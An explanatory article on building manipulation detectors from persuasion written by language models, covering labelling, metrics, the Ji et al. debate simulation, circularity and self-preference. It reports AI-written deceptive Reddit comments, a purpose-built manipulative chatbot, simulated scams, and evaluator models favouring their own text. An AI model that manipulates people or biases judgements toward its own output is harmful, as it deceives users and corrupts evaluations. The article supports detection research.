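# Training manipulation detectors on persuasion written by language models

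## What is a manipulation detector, and why train one on machine-written text?

A manipulation detector is a program that estimates whether a text manipulates the person it addresses. It is a type of classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories or scores how well each input fits one. Researchers build detectors to find propaganda in the news, to spot abuse in private conversations and, increasingly, to monitor what chatbots write. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for instance, presents an interface that exposes manipulative tactics in the replies of language models, the programs behind chatbots. Interest has grown because these models now change people's minds in experiments. In a study that Simon (2026) describes in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, more than 42,000 people in the UK argued about politics with 19 language models, and their attitudes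 moved by around 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

A detector needs many labelled examples to learn from, and examples labelled by human readers are scarce and expensive. Researchers have therefore begun to train detectors on synthetic data, which is text written by a language model. Often a language model assigns the labels too.

The word "detector" covers programs that answer quite different questions. Consider a short speech, invented for the purpose, to a town council:

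> If you cut the night bus, nurses will have to walk home in the dark. Three were attacked on that road last winter. Either you vote to keep the bus, or you do not care what happens to them.

One could ask which rhetorical strategies the speaker uses. The first sentence predicts a consequence, the next offers evidence, and the last appeals to the councillors' guilt. A program could score these strategies without knowing whether any of the speech is true. One could also ask whether the speech contains a known manipulative technique. It does, because the last sentence presents two options as if they were the only ones, though a councillor might care about the nurses and prefer to pay for taxis. Whether the speech manipulates the councillors is harder to say, because the answer depends on facts outside the text. If the attacks happened, the speech is a heated appeal with one bad argument. If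 the speaker made them up, the same words are a deception.

### Persuasion, manipulation and rhetorical strategy

Persuasion here means any attempt, fair or unfair, to change what someone believes or does through communication. Manipulation is the kind of persuasion that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement, for example by deception or pressure, instead of giving reasons the person can weigh. Rational persuasion, another kind, relies on evidence and open argument. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) and *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, use the terms this way. Other writers, including Simon, use "persuasion" only for the honest kind, so the word may mean different things in different headlines.

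A rhetorical strategy is the kind of appeal an argument makes, whether or not the argument is true or fair. Ji, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *A Generalizable Rhetorical Strategy Annotation Model Using LLM-based Debate Simulation and Labelling*, who trained a classifier on machine-written debates, distinguish four:

- A causal argument explains or predicts the consequences of an action, with or without evidence.
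- An empirical argument rests on statistics, examples, anecdotes or cited sources.
- An emotional argument uses impassioned or provocative language to express or evoke feelings.
- A moral argument appeals to right and wrong, justice, duty or the greater good.

These categories don't depend on whether a text is honest. An argument that cites a fabricated statistic still counts as empirical, and a sincere eulogy would score high on emotion. Even a perfect detector of rhetorical strategies would therefore not be a manipulation detector.

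Persuasion techniques come closer. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles*, Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues (2019) define eighteen of them, including loaded language, appeal to fear, the straw man and the black-and-white fallacy, which is the either-or move in the council speech. They included only techniques that a reader can recognise from the article alone. That rule is sensible for a labelling project, but it excludes card stacking, the one-sided selection of facts, because spotting it means checking other sources. Card stacking is one of the most common ways to mislead people with true statements.

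Philosophers have not settled what manipulation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) sorts most accounts into three families. The first holds that manipulation bypasses reason. A strict reading of this covers subliminal advertising (if it worked) but misses guilt trips and nagging, which the target notices and thinks about. A loose reading, which counts any influence by non-rational means, even includes graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview. The second family treats manipulation as trickery, which fits Iago's treatment of Othello but not nagging or peer pressure. The third treats it as pressure short of coercion, which leaves out pure misdirection. Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure covers most cases but doesn't explain what the two have in common.

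*Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) likewise finds the bypassing test too broad and too narrow, and harder to apply than a test of whether the influence is hidden. Jones and Bergen suspect that in many cases there is no clear line between rational and manipulative persuasion, and give the selective use of facts as an example. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records the same disagreement among researchers who study AI.

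Anyone building a detector needs a definition of manipulation, because the people or models who label the examples need instructions. *MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a collection of film dialogues, defines mental manipulation as using language to influence, alter or control someone's psychological state or perception for the manipulator's benefit. Taken literally, that covers an honest request for a pay rise. The definition of Akbulut and colleagues would exclude such a request, because it requires the speaker to deliberately circumvent or weaken the other person's capacity to reason. Two programs called "manipulation detectors" can therefore have learned to detect different things.

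### Training, fine-tuning and zero-shot use

A detector is trained on texts paired with labels. A label is the answer somebody has judged right for that text, which may be "manipulative" or "not manipulative", the name of a technique, or a score between 0 and 1. During training, the program predicts each text's label, and an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers to bring later predictions closer to the labels. A program can score well on texts it was trained on by memorising them, so developers measure its performance on a test set of labelled texts kept out of training.

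Developers rarely train a detector from scratch. In fine-tuning, they take a language model that has already learned the general patterns of a language from a large body of text, and train it further on labelled examples of one task. In zero-shot detection, the user asks a general language model whether a passage is manipulative, without fine-tuning the model first. If the user adds a few solved examples to the question, the method is called few-shot.

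Wang and colleagues tried all three on their film dialogues. GPT-4 Turbo, used zero-shot, flagged as manipulative 312 of the 899 dialogues that human readers had unanimously judged free of manipulation. The much smaller Llama-2-13B flagged 879. The models tended to mistake general nastiness, such as profanity, for manipulation. Fine-tuning on the film dialogues raised Llama-2-13B's accuracy from 70% to 77%. These models are now several generations old, so their scores don't show what a current model can do zero-shot, but the comparison between a fine-tuned detector and a general model is still the natural one to make.

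### Four measures of agreement

Studies of detectors report their results in four main measures, and each can flatter a detector in its own way.

Rank correlation, usually Spearman's, measures how closely the detector's ranking of the texts matches the readers' ranking. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one reverses the other. It suits graded scores but depends only on their order, so a detector that rates every text far too low can still get a correlation of 1.

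Cohen's kappa measures how far two labellers agree beyond what chance would produce. Suppose two labellers judge ten passages, each calls five of them manipulative, and they agree on eight. If they had assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would agree on five on average. They agreed on three more than that, out of a possible five more, so kappa is 3/5, or 0.6. If each had called nine of the ten passages manipulative, the same eight agreements would give a kappa slightly below zero, because chance alone would produce 8.2 on average.

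F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged texts that are manipulative, and recall, the share of manipulative texts that the detector flags. It is low if either is low, but when most texts are manipulative, a detector can score well by flagging almost everything. About 69% of the film dialogues in the test set were manipulative, and Llama-2-13B, used zero-shot, labeled nearly all the dialogues manipulative. Its precision of 0.693 and recall of 0.997 gave it an F1 of 0.82, higher than GPT-4 Turbo's 0.73, even though GPT-4 Turbo was better at telling manipulative dialogues from the rest. Macro F1, which averages the F1 for manipulative texts and the F1 for the rest, ranks GPT-4 Turbo higher, at 0.63 against 0.45 for Llama-2-13B.

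AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. *Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016) used the wording of people's opinions to predict who would change their minds, and did only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.54.

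### What people have written and labelled

Da San Martino and colleagues produced the most careful set of labelled techniques, and their work shows why such labelling is expensive. They had professional annotators mark every propagandistic fragment in 451 news articles. They decided against crowdsourcing, partly because eighteen techniques take a long time to learn and partly because, in early trials, ordinary readers seldom recognised propaganda that matched their own beliefs. Even the professionals agreed poorly at first, scoring 0.31 in a trial of six articles on a strict scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The team had to add a second stage in which pairs of annotators discussed their differences with a third person. Most of the differences arose because one annotator had missed a fragment, not because the two had labelled it differently.

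The work took 395 hours and yielded 7,485 fragments, about 19 an hour. Of these, 2,547 were loaded language and 15 were straw men, too few to teach a classifier much about straw men. *SemEval-2020 Task 11* (2020), a public competition, extended the collection to 536 articles and 8,981 fragments, but loaded language was still about twice as common as the next most common technique.

ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, provides a large number of arguments. Users post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their view. Tan and colleagues collected more than 20,000 of these discussions. But a delta doesn't show whether the reply persuaded through evidence, charm or a lie. *Change My View?* (2026) adds that the forum's users have chosen to debate in good faith, and that non-Western issues and polarising political topics are under-represented. It also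 notes that a delta is one person's yes-or-no verdict, which probably misses smaller shifts of opinion.

In *Persuasion for Good*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019) labelled the methods people used to persuade each other. They paired up online workers and had one try to persuade the other to give part of their pay to the charity Save the Children. They then labelled 300 of the 1,017 conversations, sentence by sentence, with ten persuasion strategies. Their four coders agreed well after several rounds of practice and revision, so people can label persuasion consistently when the coders are few and the subject is narrow. But the narrow subject also makes the labels less useful elsewhere. One of the ten strategies is asking whether the other person has heard of the charity, which seems of little use to a detector in an argument about immigration.

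MentalManip is the only one of these collections labelled for manipulation as such. It contains 4,000 dialogues from film scripts, each labelled by three student annotators. All three agreed on 2,915 dialogues, and Fleiss' kappa (similar to Cohen's, but for more than two annotators) was 0.596. The MentalManip paper calls this moderate agreement and attributes it to the subjectivity of the judgement. Film dialogue also differs from ordinary speech. *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) criticises films for following tropes and uses reality shows instead. *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection* (2025) introduces 5,000 dialogues from web videos, which include the hesitations and interruptions that screenwriters leave out. Both are improvements, though people on reality shows know they are being filmed.

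Readers also disagree about labels other than "manipulation". When Ji and colleagues asked online participants to rate arguments for the four rhetorical strategies on a five-point scale, average agreement (Cohen's kappa) was only 0.148. It rose to 0.321 when the researchers reduced the ratings to yes or no. With agreement that low, a project needs several readers for every text, which multiplies the cost of labelling.

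### The case for synthetic data

The obvious attraction of machine-written text is its volume. *Building Resilient Information Ecosystems* (2025) describes a collection in which three language models each attacked 972 news articles with each of 23 persuasion techniques, once as a press release and once as a social media post. The collection contains 134,136 texts, with equal numbers for rare and common techniques.

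Spreading examples evenly across topics and techniques matters as much as having many of them. In human-written collections, certain techniques tend to appear with certain topics. If most appeals to fear in the training data concern immigration, a classifier can do well by learning the vocabulary of immigration. A developer who generates the text with a language model can remove that shortcut by requesting every technique on every topic. Each request also supplies a provisional label, since text generated in response to a request for a straw man is presumably a straw man, provided the model followed the request.

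Using synthetic data also avoids manipulating people for research. Akbulut and colleagues consider it indefensible to cause real harm in an experiment, and designed their own studies, with 10,101 participants, around low-level harms. In April 2025, it emerged that researchers from the University of Zurich had secretly posted AI-written comments on ChangeMyView from accounts that posed as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, among others (Retraction Watch, *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025). The moderators filed a complaint, and the university gave the principal investigator a formal warning. Two language models can argue with each other without deceiving anyone. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use this approach in *Communication is All You Need* to generate arguments for breaking social taboos, such as picking flowers in a cemetery. But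 because no person received the arguments, the data contain no evidence that they worked on anyone.

Researchers have already used machine-written text to train detectors of abusive language. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a review, reports that fine-tuning on machine-written toxic statements substantially improved classifiers, especially at catching veiled toxicity that human annotators struggle to identify. Machine-written examples did worse than human-labelled ones in a test on the sentiment of film reviews, cited in *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models* (2025). A classifier trained on 3,000 human-labelled examples, which cost $221 to $300, reached 88% accuracy, while one trained on 6,000 examples from GPT-3 reached 76%. GPT-3 dates from 2020 and current models write far better, so the size of that gap is out of date.

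A more lasting worry is that models won't write some kinds of text. The abuse-detection review warns that synthetic examples reflect each model's safety training, which makes certain kinds of harmful content less likely to appear, and Ma and colleagues note that models often refuse to argue for taboo behaviour. Developers also train commercial models not to manipulate people, so a detector trained on their output may get many examples of mild manipulation but very few of severe manipulation.

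## How is a detector built from debates between language models?

Ji and colleagues at Cornell, Georgia Tech and Dartmouth published the best-documented detector of this kind in November 2025 through EMNLP, a natural language processing conference. It scores an argument for four rhetorical strategies: causal, empirical, emotional and moral. It does not detect manipulation, and its training data has no labels for deception or coercion. But the same method could be used with other categories, so it shows what a developer would have to do to train a manipulation detector on machine-written debates.

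### The choice of categories

Earlier researchers who labelled persuasive text often started from Aristotle's three appeals: logos (reasoning), pathos (emotion) and ethos (credibility). Ji and colleagues found that studies used "logos" inconsistently, sometimes for evidence and sometimes for logical reasoning, which is a problem for annotators. They therefore split it into an empirical category for evidence and a causal category for reasoning about consequences. They limited the second category to consequences because they considered the rules of formal logic too narrow and too hard to turn into instructions.

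They also separated moral appeals from emotional ones. An appeal to compassion or to anger at a betrayal counts as moral because it refers to a principle of right and wrong, while an appeal to fear, hope or sadness counts as emotional. The two are hard to tell apart in practice. Both examples of emotional argument that the team gave annotators could pass for moral ones. One defends gay people as having "done nothing wrong", and the other attacks footballers for earning "disgusting weekly salaries" while health workers risk their lives. Each argument gets a separate score for each strategy, so it can be high on both.

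Ethos has no category of its own. Citing a credible source counts as empirical, but a speaker who wins trust through patience and friendliness may use none of the four strategies. This omission does little harm in a study of political debate, but it would matter a great deal in a detector meant for fraud, where most of the effort often goes into winning the victim's trust.

### From keywords to debates

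The team began with 475 topical keywords from Opposing Viewpoints, a reference database on contested issues in the United States. Two annotators judged whether each keyword had at least two distinct and opposing views in American public discussion. The team kept the 146 keywords for which both said yes, among them marijuana, voter registration and universal health care. Annotators also sorted these topics into 121 political and 25 non-political ones, and the team later used this division for testing.

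GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, then turned each keyword into two opposing stances. In many pairs, one stance simply negates the other, such as "We should legalize marijuana" and "We should not legalize marijuana". From this step on, people did not write or label any of the training data, although they did write the prompts and choose the examples in them.

Two agents, each a language model with a role and a set of standing instructions, debate each pair of stances. One is called the persuader and the other the persuadee, but each defends a stance and tries to win the other over. Both are instructed to act like real people in an online political debate, not to give in easily, and to keep each argument to 100 tokens, or roughly 75 words. In each debate, they are also told either to use one of the four strategies or to avoid it completely, so each topic produces eight debates.

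The negative examples come from the "avoid" debates, so the data contain arguments with and without each strategy on every topic, such as emotional and unemotional arguments about marijuana.

Language models don't always follow such instructions, so the team had a checking agent decide, after each argument, whether it uses the named strategy. If the answer doesn't match what that debate calls for, a further prompt triggers a revision. This cycle can run at most twice per argument. The revision can replace the whole argument but must keep its stance. The data is therefore probably cleaner than ordinary speech, because an argument that only half uses a strategy is likely to be rewritten.

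Another agent removes redundant courtesies such as "I understand" and "I appreciate". A round ends once both sides have spoken, and the system then checks it as a whole. If the debaters have wandered off topic or repeated themselves, they redo the round. If they have reached agreement, the debate ends. Otherwise it continues, up to a limit of five rounds.

Under these rules, eight debates on each of 146 topics make 1,168 debates, with at most ten arguments each (five rounds of two), or 11,680 arguments in total. The dataset contains 11,420, about 9.8 per debate, with an average length of 63.4 words. The other 260 are presumably missing because some debates ended early in agreement. Since so few are missing, the agents must rarely have agreed before the last round, and the dataset contains very little persuasion that succeeded.

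Each strategy has nearly the same number of arguments, from 2,832 in the emotional debates to 2,878 in the empirical ones, a balance rarely found in collections of human-written text.

Two arguments that society should not prioritise expanding civil liberties show the effect of the instructions. The agent told to use empirical argument cited the London riots of 2011, when "temporary curfews were imposed, leading to a 70% reduction in crime rates". The agent told to avoid empirical argument asserted, without evidence, that "certain restrictions are necessary to maintain order and stability". The first argument gives no source for the 70% figure, and no step in the process checks facts. This does not harm a detector of rhetorical strategies, but a detector of deception would have to tell an invented statistic from a real one.

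### The generator behind the debates

Ji and colleagues adapted their debate generator from earlier work by an overlapping team. *Communication Makes Perfect* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the published version of *Communication is All You Need*, divided the writing of a persuasive dialogue among several agents because a single model did it badly. Asked to write whole dialogues about sensitive scenarios, GPT-4 failed in all ten attempts and OpenAI's o1-preview failed in six of ten. The dialogues o1-preview produced were simplistic, and the persuadee hardly argued back.

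The generator has six groups of agents, including the speakers. A monitor catches incomplete, repetitive or off-topic lines, and an editor removes politeness. An annotator scores how far each speaker has moved from the original position, on a scale from 0 to 1. A regulator checks that the dialogue is logical, prompts the speakers for new strategies when they recycle old ones, and controls when the dialogue ends. The last agent rewrites the finished dialogue to make it flow.

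The speakers in the original generator argued mostly about social norms and chose their own strategies. When Ma and colleagues had people label 25 of the dialogues, logical appeals and predictions of outcomes were the most common strategies. A detector trained on such data would have few examples of the rarer strategies to learn from. Ma and colleagues also tried telling the speakers to use only logical or only emotional persuasion. They printed three sample exchanges in which the speakers complied, but didn't measure how often they did. Ji and colleagues built their design around such instructions, adding an instruction to avoid a strategy and an agent that checks for compliance.

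It is not entirely clear which model wrote the debates. Ji and colleagues name GPT-4o as the model that wrote the stances and labelled the arguments, but describe the debates only as "GPT-generated". In the original generator, GPT-3.5 played the speakers and most of the other roles, and GPT-4 served as monitor and regulator. Ma and colleagues had tried other setups first. Using GPT-3.5 in every role produced very short exchanges, using GPT-4 in every role produced the best ones but cost more, and Claude 3 refused to argue for breaking taboos. They rejected GPT-4o because it periodically went off topic. If Ji and colleagues kept the original arrangement, GPT-3.5 wrote most of the debates. That seems more likely than GPT-4o, but their paper doesn't confirm this. All these models are far behind current ones.

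Ma and colleagues tested whether their dialogues sounded human. Two native English speakers rewrote 400 machine-written utterances, and three annotators tried to pick out the machine's version from each pair. Their accuracy was between 51% and 56%, hardly better than guessing. But the rewriters had to preserve the original meaning, so the annotators were comparing machine-written arguments with edited versions of the same arguments. The test therefore reveals little about whether the dialogues resemble how people argue when they choose their own points.

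In a second test, two annotators rated 50 whole dialogues on a scale from 1 to 3. They gave full marks for clarity, but only 2.34 for introducing relevant new information and 2.56 for sounding human. They found that speakers repeated their points in slightly different words, used overly formal language and had less to add as the conversation went on.

*Enhancing LLM-Based Persuasion Simulations with Cultural and Speaker-Specific Information*, a later paper by the team (Ma, Zhang and colleagues), gives another weakness of simulated persuasion, "stance oscillation", as a reason for its new prompting method. Something like it appears in the examples that Ji and colleagues published. For the stance "We should not allow hunting altogether", one agent described deer starving in winter and disease spreading through herds, which is the usual argument for hunting. Another argument for the same stance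 opposed hunting. This does little harm to a detector of emotional language, since the starving deer are an emotional appeal whichever side they support. It would do more harm to a detector that had to judge whether a speaker was consistent or sincere.

### From ratings to labels

Ji and colleagues labeled the arguments with GPT-4o's ratings. The simplest method would have been to use the instructions, with a label of 1 for arguments from debates where agents were told to use emotional appeals and 0 for those where they were told to avoid them. But the ratings account for agents that didn't follow their instructions, and they show how strongly an argument uses a strategy. They also cover all four strategies for every argument, including the three that its instructions didn't mention. If an argument from a moral debate is full of statistics, the empirical detector can learn from it too.

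Five copies of GPT-4o rated each argument. Each copy adopted a different persona, a short demographic profile specifying sex, age, race, education and party affiliation. The team took the proportions of these traits from American population data to imitate some of the variety among human annotators. All five copies received the same definitions, along with two example arguments for each strategy. The team used only examples that three people had independently labelled the same way.

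Each persona answered on a five-point scale from 1 (the argument definitely did not use the strategy) through 3 (uncertain) to 5 (it definitely did). The five personas rated all 11,420 arguments for each of the four strategies, which produced 228,400 ratings, more than a project could reasonably ask of trained human readers.

The team averaged the five ratings for each strategy and converted the mean, *x*, to a scale from 0 to 1:

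label = (*x* − 1) / 4

Suppose the five personas rate an argument 4, 5, 4, 5 and 4 for emotional appeal. The mean is 4.4, and (4.4 − 1) / 4 gives a label of 0.85. If one persona had answered 3 instead of 4, the label would be 0.80. Each one-point change in a rating moves the label by 0.05, so labels can take only 21 values.

Averaging the ratings hides how much the personas disagree. Five ratings of 3 give a label of 0.5, and so do two 1s, a 3 and two 5s, but the personas are all unsure in the first case and mostly certain but divided in the second. For a contested category such as manipulation, a developer might want to keep the two cases apart.

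The ratings followed the instructions closely. Spearman's correlation between the instruction (use or avoid) and the label was 0.785 for emotional, 0.805 for empirical, 0.812 for causal and 0.863 for moral arguments. Even if every "use" argument outscored every "avoid" argument, the correlation would be only about 0.87, assuming an even split between the instructions and no tied labels, because a two-valued instruction can't match a full ranking. Ties raise that limit somewhat, but the separation is clearly strong. It shows that GPT-4o recognised the strategies that the generator was supposed to produce, but not whether people would recognise them too.

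### Training the detector

Ji and colleagues trained smaller models to predict GPT-4o's ratings, an approach known as distillation. GPT-4o could have scored every new text directly, but five ratings per text become expensive. They left GPT-4o's scoring out of their study of presidential debates because of their budget.

The researchers compared two models. RoBERTa-base, from 2019, has about 125 million parameters (adjustable numbers) and is designed to analyse text rather than hold a conversation. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, from 2024, is a chat model with more than twenty times as many parameters. Both are small enough to run without a data centre.

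The team set up the task as a regression, in which the model predicts a quantity instead of choosing a category. This lets the model learn from the difference between a label of 0.55 and one of 0.95, whereas a classifier choosing between "emotional" and "not emotional" would learn the same thing from both.

The team fine-tuned each model separately for each strategy, so the finished detector consists of four detectors that read the same text. They trained RoBERTa on 32 arguments at a time, with a learning rate (the size of the adjustment at each step) of 0.00002. To train Llama with fewer computing resources, they used QLoRA, which compresses the model's original parameters to four bits each, leaves them fixed, and trains a smaller set of added parameters.

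### Tests on new topics

Ji and colleagues left some topics out of training to check that the detector had not simply learned the topics. They randomly picked 101 of the political topics, which had 7,930 arguments, and used 80% of these arguments for training, 10% for choosing between versions of the model during training, and 10% for a first test. The second test used 1,528 arguments on the 20 remaining political topics, and the third used 1,962 arguments on the 25 non-political topics.

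The first test is the easiest because its arguments share their topics with the training data and, if the team split the data by argument rather than by debate, often come from the same debates. The other two tests don't have this overlap. The table gives the rank correlation between RoBERTa's predictions and GPT-4o's labels, averaged over three training runs.

| Strategy | Topics seen in training | New political topics | Non-political topics |
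|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 0.870 | 0.865 | 0.850 |
| Empirical | 0.931 | 0.922 | 0.913 |
| Emotional | 0.872 | 0.864 | 0.887 |
| Moral | 0.939 | 0.935 | 0.915 |

The correlations hardly fell on new topics. The largest drop was 0.024, for moral arguments on non-political topics, and the correlation for emotional arguments rose. Llama is larger but did slightly worse in all twelve comparisons, with correlations between 0.808 and 0.932.

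Causal arguments were the hardest for both models. The labels may be part of the reason, since GPT-4o's personas also agreed with one another least about causal arguments. Predictions of consequences are common in political argument, and it isn't obvious how explicit a prediction has to be to count as a strategy.

The team also reported the root mean squared error, which measures the typical distance between prediction and label and gives extra weight to large misses. For RoBERTa it ranged from 0.072 to 0.132. An error of 0.1 is equivalent to 0.4 points on the original five-point scale, or to one of the five personas changing its answer by two points. For moral arguments, the error grew by almost a third, from 0.102 on familiar topics to 0.132 on non-political ones. The rank correlation barely moved, so RoBERTa still put the arguments in nearly the right order, but the larger error matters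 to anyone who plans to flag every text above a fixed score.

These results are good evidence that the detector learned something other than topic vocabulary, and they support the decision to request every strategy on every topic. They don't show whether it works on human writing, because a language model wrote every argument in all three tests. The training and test arguments also came from the same generator, with the same prompts, length limit and removal of courtesies. Even the non-political topics may differ less from the political ones than they seem to, since the published instructions have the agents imagine an online political debate. GPT-4o supplied the labels for both the training and test arguments, so the correlations measure how well RoBERTa reproduces GPT-4o's judgement of text from a closely related model.

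The team trained the final version, a RoBERTa model, on 80% of the full dataset, including both political and non-political topics. On the held-out arguments, its correlation with GPT-4o's labels was 0.888 for causal, 0.890 for emotional, 0.921 for empirical and 0.950 for moral arguments. Its correlations with human ratings were lower.

### Other detectors trained on simulated conversations

Several other teams have trained detectors on conversations that language models wrote. Their methods differ from Ji and colleagues' mainly in where the labels come from, and so in what the detector learns.

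*How Do LLMs Persuade?* (Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana, 2025), a slightly earlier project, needed far less data. It trained linear probes on roughly 100 conversations per category, all written by GPT-4o. A linear probe is a simple classifier whose input is a language model's internal activity as it processes a text. The model here was Llama-3.2-3B. One probe distinguished logical, emotional and credibility appeals, so it covered the ethos that Ji and colleagues left out. Another predicted whether the persuasion succeeded. This second probe separated success from failure perfectly by the second-to-last turn on a separate collection of GPT-written conversations. But those conversations usually make the outcome obvious in the persuadee's final reply, and GPT-4 supplied the labels for the test.

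Probes need little extra computation when the model being probed is already producing the conversation, because they use internal activity that the model has already computed. This would suit a company that monitors its own chatbot. A detector like RoBERTa needs only the text, so someone outside the company can use it too.

*ConVAWG* (2026) is closer in subject to manipulation. It generates dialogues about violence against women and girls, with the abusive behaviours specified in advance, and uses the intended behaviour as the label. DeBERTaV3, a model similar to RoBERTa, was trained to sort the utterances into eight behaviours and reached a macro F1 of 0.782, well ahead of zero-shot language models. This score depends on how well the generator followed its instructions as well as on how well the detector classifies the text. If the generator produces a mild remark instead of the specified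 threat, a detector that correctly classifies it as mild is marked wrong. Ji and colleagues avoided this problem by labelling the text after it was written, but their labels depend on GPT-4o's judgement.

Lochstampfor and Roy (2026), in *An Expanded Synthetic Conversation Dataset for Multi-Turn Smishing Detection*, simulated text-message fraud against elderly people. Two agents played the scammer and the victim in 10,985 conversations covering eight types of scam, such as fake romances and staged kidnappings. Both agents used Qwen 2.5 14B, which the researchers could run on their own computers. They chose this setup partly because it gave them more freedom to simulate scams than a commercial service would, and it is one way to deal with models that refuse to write severe manipulation.

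The labels record how each scam ended: the victim complied, complied in part, or refused. The best classifier predicted the ending correctly in 79.7% of the 1,099 test conversations, which were also synthetic. Every conversation in the collection is a scam, so a detector trained only on it can't learn how fraud differs from a genuine message from a bank. The endings also depend on how the model plays a victim, so the third of victims who complied fully in the simulated kidnappings isn't an estimate of how often real people would.

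The project is most useful for its record of what went wrong in the simulation. An opening line from the grandparent scam, "Hi Grandma", had spread to other scams and remained in more than 1,000 of their conversations. In the first version of the dataset, 49.8% of the labels didn't match the conversations. The researchers corrected 3.9% of the labels in the new version but left another 5,734 possible problems for later review, so the true error rate may be higher.

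Lochstampfor and Roy also found that prohibitions could backfire. When they added examples of a forbidden format to the scammer's instructions, the share of the scammer's turns containing that format rose from about 15% to about 40%. Ji and colleagues' "avoid" instructions carry a similar risk, since they name and define the strategy the agent must not use. Their checking agent is a sensible precaution, and a developer who generated "non-manipulative" examples by forbidding manipulation would need one too.

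The checking and labelling steps both depend on a language model being able to recognise the category in question. For manipulative tactics, one small trial suggests that this is doubtful. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* set out to use a classifier to identify which of 17 tactics appeared in a chatbot's replies. Two of the researchers annotated 100 replies and agreed only moderately, with a kappa between 0.352 and 0.486. A language model's agreement with them was between 0.010 and 0.106, barely above chance. The researchers dropped the classifier and took the tactics directly from the manipulative chatbot, whose choices they could see because they had built it. A developer who generates training data could likewise use the chatbot's own record of its tactics as labels, but would still need to check that the tactics appear in the text.

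## How much of the accuracy is a language model agreeing with itself?

Ji and colleagues' detector of rhetorical strategies reproduced GPT-4o's labels with rank correlations of around 0.9. These figures are not a direct measure of accuracy, because the arguments, the training labels and the test labels all came from GPT models. Using the same or related models to write, select, label and test the data is called circularity. The labels may still be right, but some of the agreement would appear even if they were wrong.

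### Where the circularity enters

One source of this agreement is that GPT models both write and label the arguments. A GPT model asked for an emotional argument writes what its training associates with one, and GPT-4o relies on similar associations when it rates the result. Ji and colleagues print two examples of arguments written to be emotional, one about organic food and one about hunting. Both contain the word "heart-wrenching" and an invitation to "imagine" a scene of suffering. Two examples are weak evidence, but they show how a label could come to track a model's stock phrases. Emotional appeals that people word differently may be missing from the data entirely.

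The checking agent's rewrites can also raise measured accuracy by making borderline cases rarer. Suppose that 20 of every 100 arguments are borderline, and that a detector is right about 95% of the clear ones and 60% of the borderline ones. Its overall accuracy is 88%. If the checking agent turns 15 of the borderline arguments into clear ones, the same detector scores about 93%.

The check can also teach the detector something false. Suppose a speaker in the debate about the night bus says, "My mother takes that bus home." If the checking agent doesn't classify this quiet remark as an emotional appeal, it will send the remark back for something stronger when the speaker was told to use emotion, and let it through when the speaker was told to avoid emotion. GPT-4o may then give the remark a low emotional score, and the detector learns to treat subtle emotional appeals as unemotional. The check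 also helps explain why GPT-4o's labels followed the generator's instructions so closely, since a model had already judged every argument on much the same question and sent back those that didn't match the instructions.

Training then passes GPT-4o's labelling biases to the detector. If GPT-4o gave a high empirical score to any sentence with a number in it, training would push the detector to do the same. The test labels also come from GPT-4o, so the detector would score well for copying this bias and would lose points wherever it was right and GPT-4o was wrong.

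The agreement among GPT-4o's five personas doesn't resolve this. Their average kappa was 0.541 on the five-point scale, against 0.148 for the human participants, and Ji and colleagues count this consistency in favour of machine labelling. It shows that the labels are reproducible, but reproducible labels can still be wrong. All five personas are the same model, so their agreement mainly measures how little the demographic profiles change its answers.

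### What agreement with the labels guarantees

Suppose the detector's scores correlate with the machine labels at *a*, and the machine labels correlate with the human consensus (the average rating of several readers) at *b*. It seems natural to expect that if *a* is very high, the detector must agree with people about as well as the labels do. In fact its correlation with the human consensus, *c*, can lie anywhere in this range:

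*ab* ± √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²))

The range exists because the correlations among three sets of scores for the same texts constrain each other. They must satisfy 1 + 2*abc* − *a*² − *b*² − *c*² ≥ 0, and solving for *c* gives the formula. The same condition holds for Spearman's correlation, which is an ordinary correlation between ranks.

A correlation is the cosine of the angle between two directions. For the empirical strategy, the correlation between the detector and the labels (*a*) was 0.921, an angle of about 23°, and the correlation between the readers and the labels (*b*) was 0.622, an angle of about 52°. The detector and the readers are therefore between about 29° and 74° apart, so the correlation between them is between 0.27 and 0.88.

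The detector's agreement with people is at the top of the range if its departures from GPT-4o's labels correct GPT-4o's mistakes, and at the bottom if they occur where GPT-4o had agreed with people.

This is an illustration, because *a* comes from the whole test set and *b* only from the arguments that people rated. The worst case did not occur, but showing that required human ratings. The measured correlation between detector and readers on the rated arguments was 0.637.

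Making the labels agree better with people would raise the detector's guaranteed minimum correlation with people far more than making the detector match the labels more closely. With *b* at 0.622, the detector would have to correlate with the labels at about 0.99 to guarantee a correlation of even 0.5 with people. If *b* were 0.9 and *a* stayed at 0.921, the minimum would be 0.66.

### Models as judges of their own text

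Most research on whether models favour their own text concerns judgements of quality. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise 1,000 articles from each of two news collections. Each model then compared its own summaries with those written by the other models and by people, without being told who wrote each one. The models tended to favour their own. GPT-4 could pick out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. When the researchers trained models to recognise their own text, the models that became better at recognising it also favoured it more.

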